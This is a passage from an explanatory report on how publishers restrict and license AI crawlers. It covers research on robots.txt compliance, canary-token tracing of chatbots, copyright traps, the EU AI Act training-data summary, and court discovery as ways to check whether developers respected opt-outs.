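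*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* tested 180 pages that had refused a program that only claimed to be Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher. When Anthropic's real fetcher requested the same pages, it received 77% of them. Most of these sites were apparently refusing an unproven claim to be Anthropic, so measuring blocking by sending only a crawler's name will overstate how many sites reject the company.

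### Who has adopted what

RSL has strong support among publishers. Headlines on the RSL Collective's *Press* page name Reddit, Yahoo, Medium, Ziff Davis and People Inc. as early backers, and the specification's editors include staff of Condé Nast, Yahoo, O'Reilly Media and the network company Fastly. No large AI model developer is listed among the specification's editors or acknowledged contributors. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to honour a shared robots.txt entry, but that entry states a preference, and they pay nothing per page to honour it. A publisher that requires tokens today should therefore expect most AI crawlers to leave without an article, which may suit it for `/wire/` but brings in no money for `/articles/`.

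Blocking is much more common than charging. In their conference slides for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that about 14% of the top 10,000 sites actively block AI crawlers and about 11% restrict them in robots.txt. At least 5.7% of the sites using Cloudflare had switched on its "Block AI" setting. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* used a different, later sample, in which 32% of sites refused at least one of eight AI names. Sites asked for payment per crawl in only 3.9% of all refusals.

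The same sample shows how coarse these decisions are. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one of the eight names, 726 refused all eight and 350 refused only training crawlers. Just 16 refused only the fetchers that serve chatbot users, although publishers complain most about lost readers.

Developers have adopted signed identities more widely than licence tokens, perhaps because a signature helps a crawler gain access to a site without committing its operator to pay. OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for its user. But a site can only treat a missing signature as suspicious once most honest crawlers sign their requests.

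Large publishers and developers often skip these systems and negotiate directly. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their explicit restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI. A publisher with 1,000 pages is unlikely to get such a deal, and would benefit most if developers adopted a standard way to buy licences.

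### What a barrier cannot reach

Even if no crawler could reach `/wire/`, developers could get the agency's reports from the nine other client sites or from Common Crawl's existing captures.

Chatbots can also get a site's content through search engines. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested whether 18 chatbots could still report the content of experimental websites after the researchers restricted crawling in robots.txt or took the sites offline. Neither step had much effect once a search engine or the chatbot's operator had indexed the content. Chatbots often repeated text that the sites had served only to search engines' crawlers. A publisher that blocks every AI crawler but admits search engines may therefore still supply chatbots with its content.

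Citation data suggests the same. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company BuzzStream examined four million citations in AI answers in early 2026 and found only a weak relationship between blocking crawlers and being cited less. This comparison can't isolate the effect of blocking, because sites that block tend to be well-known ones that chatbots would cite anyway.

A barrier also has no effect once the server has delivered the page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) placed unique codes on web pages and asked AI services about them from two accounts. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered the second account using a page fetched for the first. After a page changed, answers could still reflect the old version for between 30 minutes and more than a day.

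This undermines payment per fetch. At RSL's sample price of $0.015 per crawl, news.example would earn $7.20 for all 480 articles. If a chatbot then answered 1,000 users from a stored copy of the storm report, the publisher would still have earned only $0.015 for that report. A developer can likewise train ten models on one download. RSL does allow a charge for each training use or each answer, but neither sends a request to the publisher's server, so the publisher has to rely on the developer to count them.

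The specification has a field where a publisher can require records of each use, information about where content came from, or periodic compliance summaries. A developer that can't produce the required format must treat the use as unlicensed. The developer produces these reports itself, so a publisher that wants to check them must negotiate a contractual right to inspect the developer's records.

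### Do crawlers follow robots.txt?

Researchers have measured compliance in several ways, and the results differ most between crawlers that collect training data and fetchers that serve chatbot users.

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used their university's web logs to study 130 bots that identified themselves. Over 40 days, they switched the sites between increasingly strict versions of robots.txt. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Bots run by search optimisation companies complied best, and AI crawlers fell in the middle. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the study, AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt.

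Bots were least likely to follow a complete ban, which is the rule a publisher cares about most. This result may overstate the fault of named companies, because some of the bots that broke the rules were probably other programs using a trusted crawler's name. A log that identifies bots by name can't distinguish these programs from the real crawler.

Liu and colleagues observed crawlers on websites they controlled. Among the major crawlers that collect training data, all but ByteDance's Bytespider followed robots.txt, but most of the crawlers used by AI assistants did not. For news.example, this suggests that a robots.txt rule for `/wire/` would keep out most large training crawlers but few AI assistant crawlers.

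Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of false names by putting a different tag in every address they gave to a service, which let them trace each request to the question that caused it. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's fetcher, and none they could attribute to xAI's.

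A fetcher that never reads robots.txt can't be following it, at least on a new site like the researchers'. The test is weaker evidence that Anthropic's fetcher follows the rules. It showed that the fetcher read robots.txt, but the researchers' file allowed everything, so there was no ban to obey. The researchers also used only two websites, both new, and AI companies may treat established newspapers differently.

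OpenAI doesn't regard this as a breach. It states in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a user starts the request. PPC Land reports that Perplexity takes the same position for its fetcher, while Anthropic applies robots.txt to all three of its bots. OpenAI has an argument, because RFC 9309 is written for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. If a person may open the storm report in a browser, a program that opens it for them seems little different.

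Publishers can reply that a person using a browser sees the page, including its advertisements and links, whereas a chatbot's user sees an answer. Sharing pages between accounts also weakens OpenAI's comparison, because a company that keeps a page and uses it to answer other people is no longer just fetching it for the person who asked.

Commercial figures are harder to interpret. Fernandez (2026), in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt*, reports data from TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and so benefits from evidence that robots.txt fails. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified reached disallowed addresses on European sites. Some fetchers did so on about half the sites that named them, others on fewer than 15%. PPC Land notes that a low count for a new fetcher may only mean that few sites have named it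 yet.

None of these studies shows whether a developer trained on a page it fetched. *Do Generative AI Assistants Respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) is also about web access, judging by its title. An operator might discard a page that its crawler fetched against the rules, or take the text from somebody else's dataset even though its own crawler obeyed every rule.

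### When robots.txt and the terms of service disagree

An auditor also has to decide which of a site's statements to test, because its robots.txt and its terms of service can give different results. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt rules closed about 5% of the text in C4 to AI crawlers, and about 28% for the most actively maintained sources. But terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

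By that count, a developer that obeyed every robots.txt would still have used a lot of text from sites whose legal pages prohibited this. Longpre and colleagues blamed web protocols not designed for AI training.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 9.5% of popular websites disallowed CCBot and 6.5% disallowed OpenAI's fetcher. For comparison, 4.0% disallowed Google's search crawler, so some of these refusals were probably aimed at crawlers in general.

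Lawenda looked for the mismatch again in October 2026, taking a random sample of 8,000 sites that linked to a terms page in each of five countries. The share of reachable sites with opt-outs on those pages ranged from 0.005% in Slovakia to 0.092% in Poland. Even in Germany, where two thirds of sites link to a terms page, opt-outs that appear only on those pages would add about 5% to the total number of opt-outs.

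This doesn't mean the mismatch has closed since 2024, because the two studies measured it differently. Longpre and colleagues weighted sites by the amount of text they supplied and counted general restrictions on crawling. Lawenda gave every site equal weight and counted only terms that mention text and data mining or AI training. The photo site in the LAION case, whose terms banned automated access without mentioning mining, would count under the first method but not the second.

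The method of Longpre and colleagues therefore suits a developer that wants to know how much of its corpus comes from sites that object in some way. If the developer only needs to find explicit AI opt-outs, reading every legal page would find few that robots.txt doesn't already contain, though those few may include opt-outs from the large publishers most likely to sue.

### Testing from the outside

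If the agency suspects that a developer has copied its reports from `/wire/`, it can look for evidence in several places, each relevant to a different part of the question.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| news.example's server log | a crawler requested a report on a certain date | whether the developer trained on it |
| unique codes on a test page | a chatbot received text served to a particular crawler | whether the text is in the model's weights |
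| a model that recites a report | the report was probably in the training data | which of the ten sites it came from |
| the developer's own records | which copy it used, and under which terms | whether the records are complete |

The server log is the best place to start when checking whether a crawler kept the terms. The publisher should keep it with dated copies of robots.txt, because a request only breaches a rule that the crawler had a chance to read. The publisher then has to confirm the crawler's identity, using either a signature or the IP addresses its operator publishes.

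Even a confirmed visit to a disallowed page may be lawful. On 14 July 2026, the consultancy FT Strategies compared publishers' robots.txt files with their known AI deals. The Spanish newspaper El País blocked Perplexity's crawler although the paper's owner has a partnership with the company, and USA Today blocked two of Meta's crawlers despite a reported relationship with it. The contracts may provide for another form of delivery, or cover other titles. An outsider can't tell from the public file alone whether a fetch broke the terms or followed a private contract, so the agency should ask news.example about its contracts before it accuses anyone.

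For the second method, Seiden and colleagues built 20 websites whose pages contained ten blanks each, such as a person's home town. The server filled the blanks with different words for every visiting crawler. If one crawler read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles, a chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had probably received the second crawler's text. One match could be chance, so they looked for consistent matches over many blanks. They identified several connections between crawlers and chatbots that the companies hadn't disclosed.

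A newspaper can't put invented details into real reports, so news.example would need a separate test page under `/wire/`. If a chatbot repeats words from that page, the publisher learns which crawler supplied them. The publisher should run the test before and after closing the path, because a chatbot may keep using an older copy of the page.

This works for text that a chatbot looks up. Detecting whether a model was trained on a page is much harder, since a model rarely memorises text that appears only once in its training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted made-up passages, which they call copyright traps, in the training data of a small language model. They couldn't detect medium-length passages repeated 100 times. They could detect longer ones repeated 1,000 times, though imperfectly, and a developer that removes duplicates could delete most of the repetitions before training.

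According to Hutiri and colleagues' summary, *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025) found cases in which crawlers ignored robots.txt and cases in which models had memorised web content. Memorisation doesn't prove that a crawler ignored robots.txt, because a model that recites a wire report may have learned it from a client site that allowed training, or from a capture made before news.example had any rule.

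### Checking the /wire/ rule with the EU's training summary

Since the agency can learn so little about training from outside tests, it might turn to what developers have to publish. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template, a provider describes its public datasets, licensed data, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. It also names its crawlers and gives the period of collection and the measures it took to respect rights reservations.

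For scraped data, the template requires the provider to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template doesn't require paths, page addresses or titles of works.

News.example might well appear on a large developer's list. Common Crawl's latest crawl averages about 53 pages per host, so a site with 1,000 pages could be in the top tenth. The table shows what the agency would then learn about its 200 reports.

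| What the developer did | What the summary probably contains |
|---|---|
| copied only the licensed pages under `/articles/` | news.example |
| copied `/articles/` and, against the rule, `/wire/` | news.example |
| copied the reports from the nine other client sites | whichever of those sites are large enough |
| took everything from a public dataset | the name of the dataset |

The first two rows look the same, so the agency can't verify the `/wire/` rule from the summary. If news.example is missing, that doesn't prove compliance either, because the site may have fallen just below the threshold. A small company that lists 1,000 domains will almost never include the site.

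The last row may help the agency most. If the developer names a public dataset, the agency can download it and search for its own reports, along with their URLs if the dataset kept them. For a private crawl, the agency gets only the list of domains.

The Apertus team has published a summary for its models. The team had also released the scripts that rebuild its training data, so anyone can check the data in far more detail than the template requires. For closed models, the summary may be the only systematic public account of the training data, and the agency has nothing to compare it with.

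The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Recital 108 of the Act rules out a work-by-work assessment of training data for copyright compliance. The AI Office can therefore pursue a provider that publishes no summary or has no credible copyright policy, but the agency shouldn't expect it to investigate the use of 200 budget reports in training.

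The agency could also complain under the Code of Practice, whose signatories must name a contact for rights holders and deal diligently with well-supported complaints. It could send its log entries and ask what happened to the pages, but the Code doesn't oblige the developer to open its records in reply.

### Disclosure in court, and how much developers should publish

A lawsuit can reveal far more. In the United States, each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers searched training data on computers that OpenAI provided, and the court later ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. In *Bartz*, the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, which no public summary in the EU's format would have shown.

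Through discovery, the agency could obtain the corpus, the crawl logs and internal messages about the rule for `/wire/`. How much this proves depends on what the developer kept. If its cleaning program removed the URLs, a text search might find all 200 reports but not show whether they came from news.example or another of the agency's clients. The agency could still sue over the copying, but would find it harder to prove that the developer ignored a particular reservation.

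Discovery is also expensive and usually confidential. Courts let developers restrict who may see their data, so other publishers may never hear what one publisher's lawyers learn. European courts generally give claimants much less access to the other side's files, and a rights holder there may need good evidence of copying before it can get more from the developer.

Rights holders argue that developers should publish much more, because the right to refuse is of little use if nobody can see whether developers respected it. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, agree that opt-outs are effective only with transparency requirements and will remain hard to enforce while developers control how to apply them. Some rights holders and members of the European Parliament want to go further by reversing the burden of proof, so that a court would presume that a developer had used a work unless the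 developer showed otherwise.

Developers answer that the choice and mixture of data is one of their main trade secrets, and a full list would let competitors copy years of work. They also say nobody could identify the owners of billions of pages. The AI Act reflects some of these concerns. Under Recital 107, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, with due regard to trade secrets.

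A developer can't know who wrote every forum post, but it could list the addresses it crawls, since it needs them in order to crawl. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in its crawls. Secrecy is a better objection than uncertain ownership, because the addresses a developer keeps after filtering reveal how it judges quality.

A lookup service would deal with much of that objection. The agency would submit a page's address, and the developer would say whether and when it had copied the page and which terms it had found. A developer with the provenance records described earlier could automate this, and could limit each rights holder to its own material so that competitors couldn't reconstruct the list. An independent auditor could compare a sample of the answers with the corpus. The service would have to accept a report's text as well as its address, so that it also finds copies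 the developer took from other sites.
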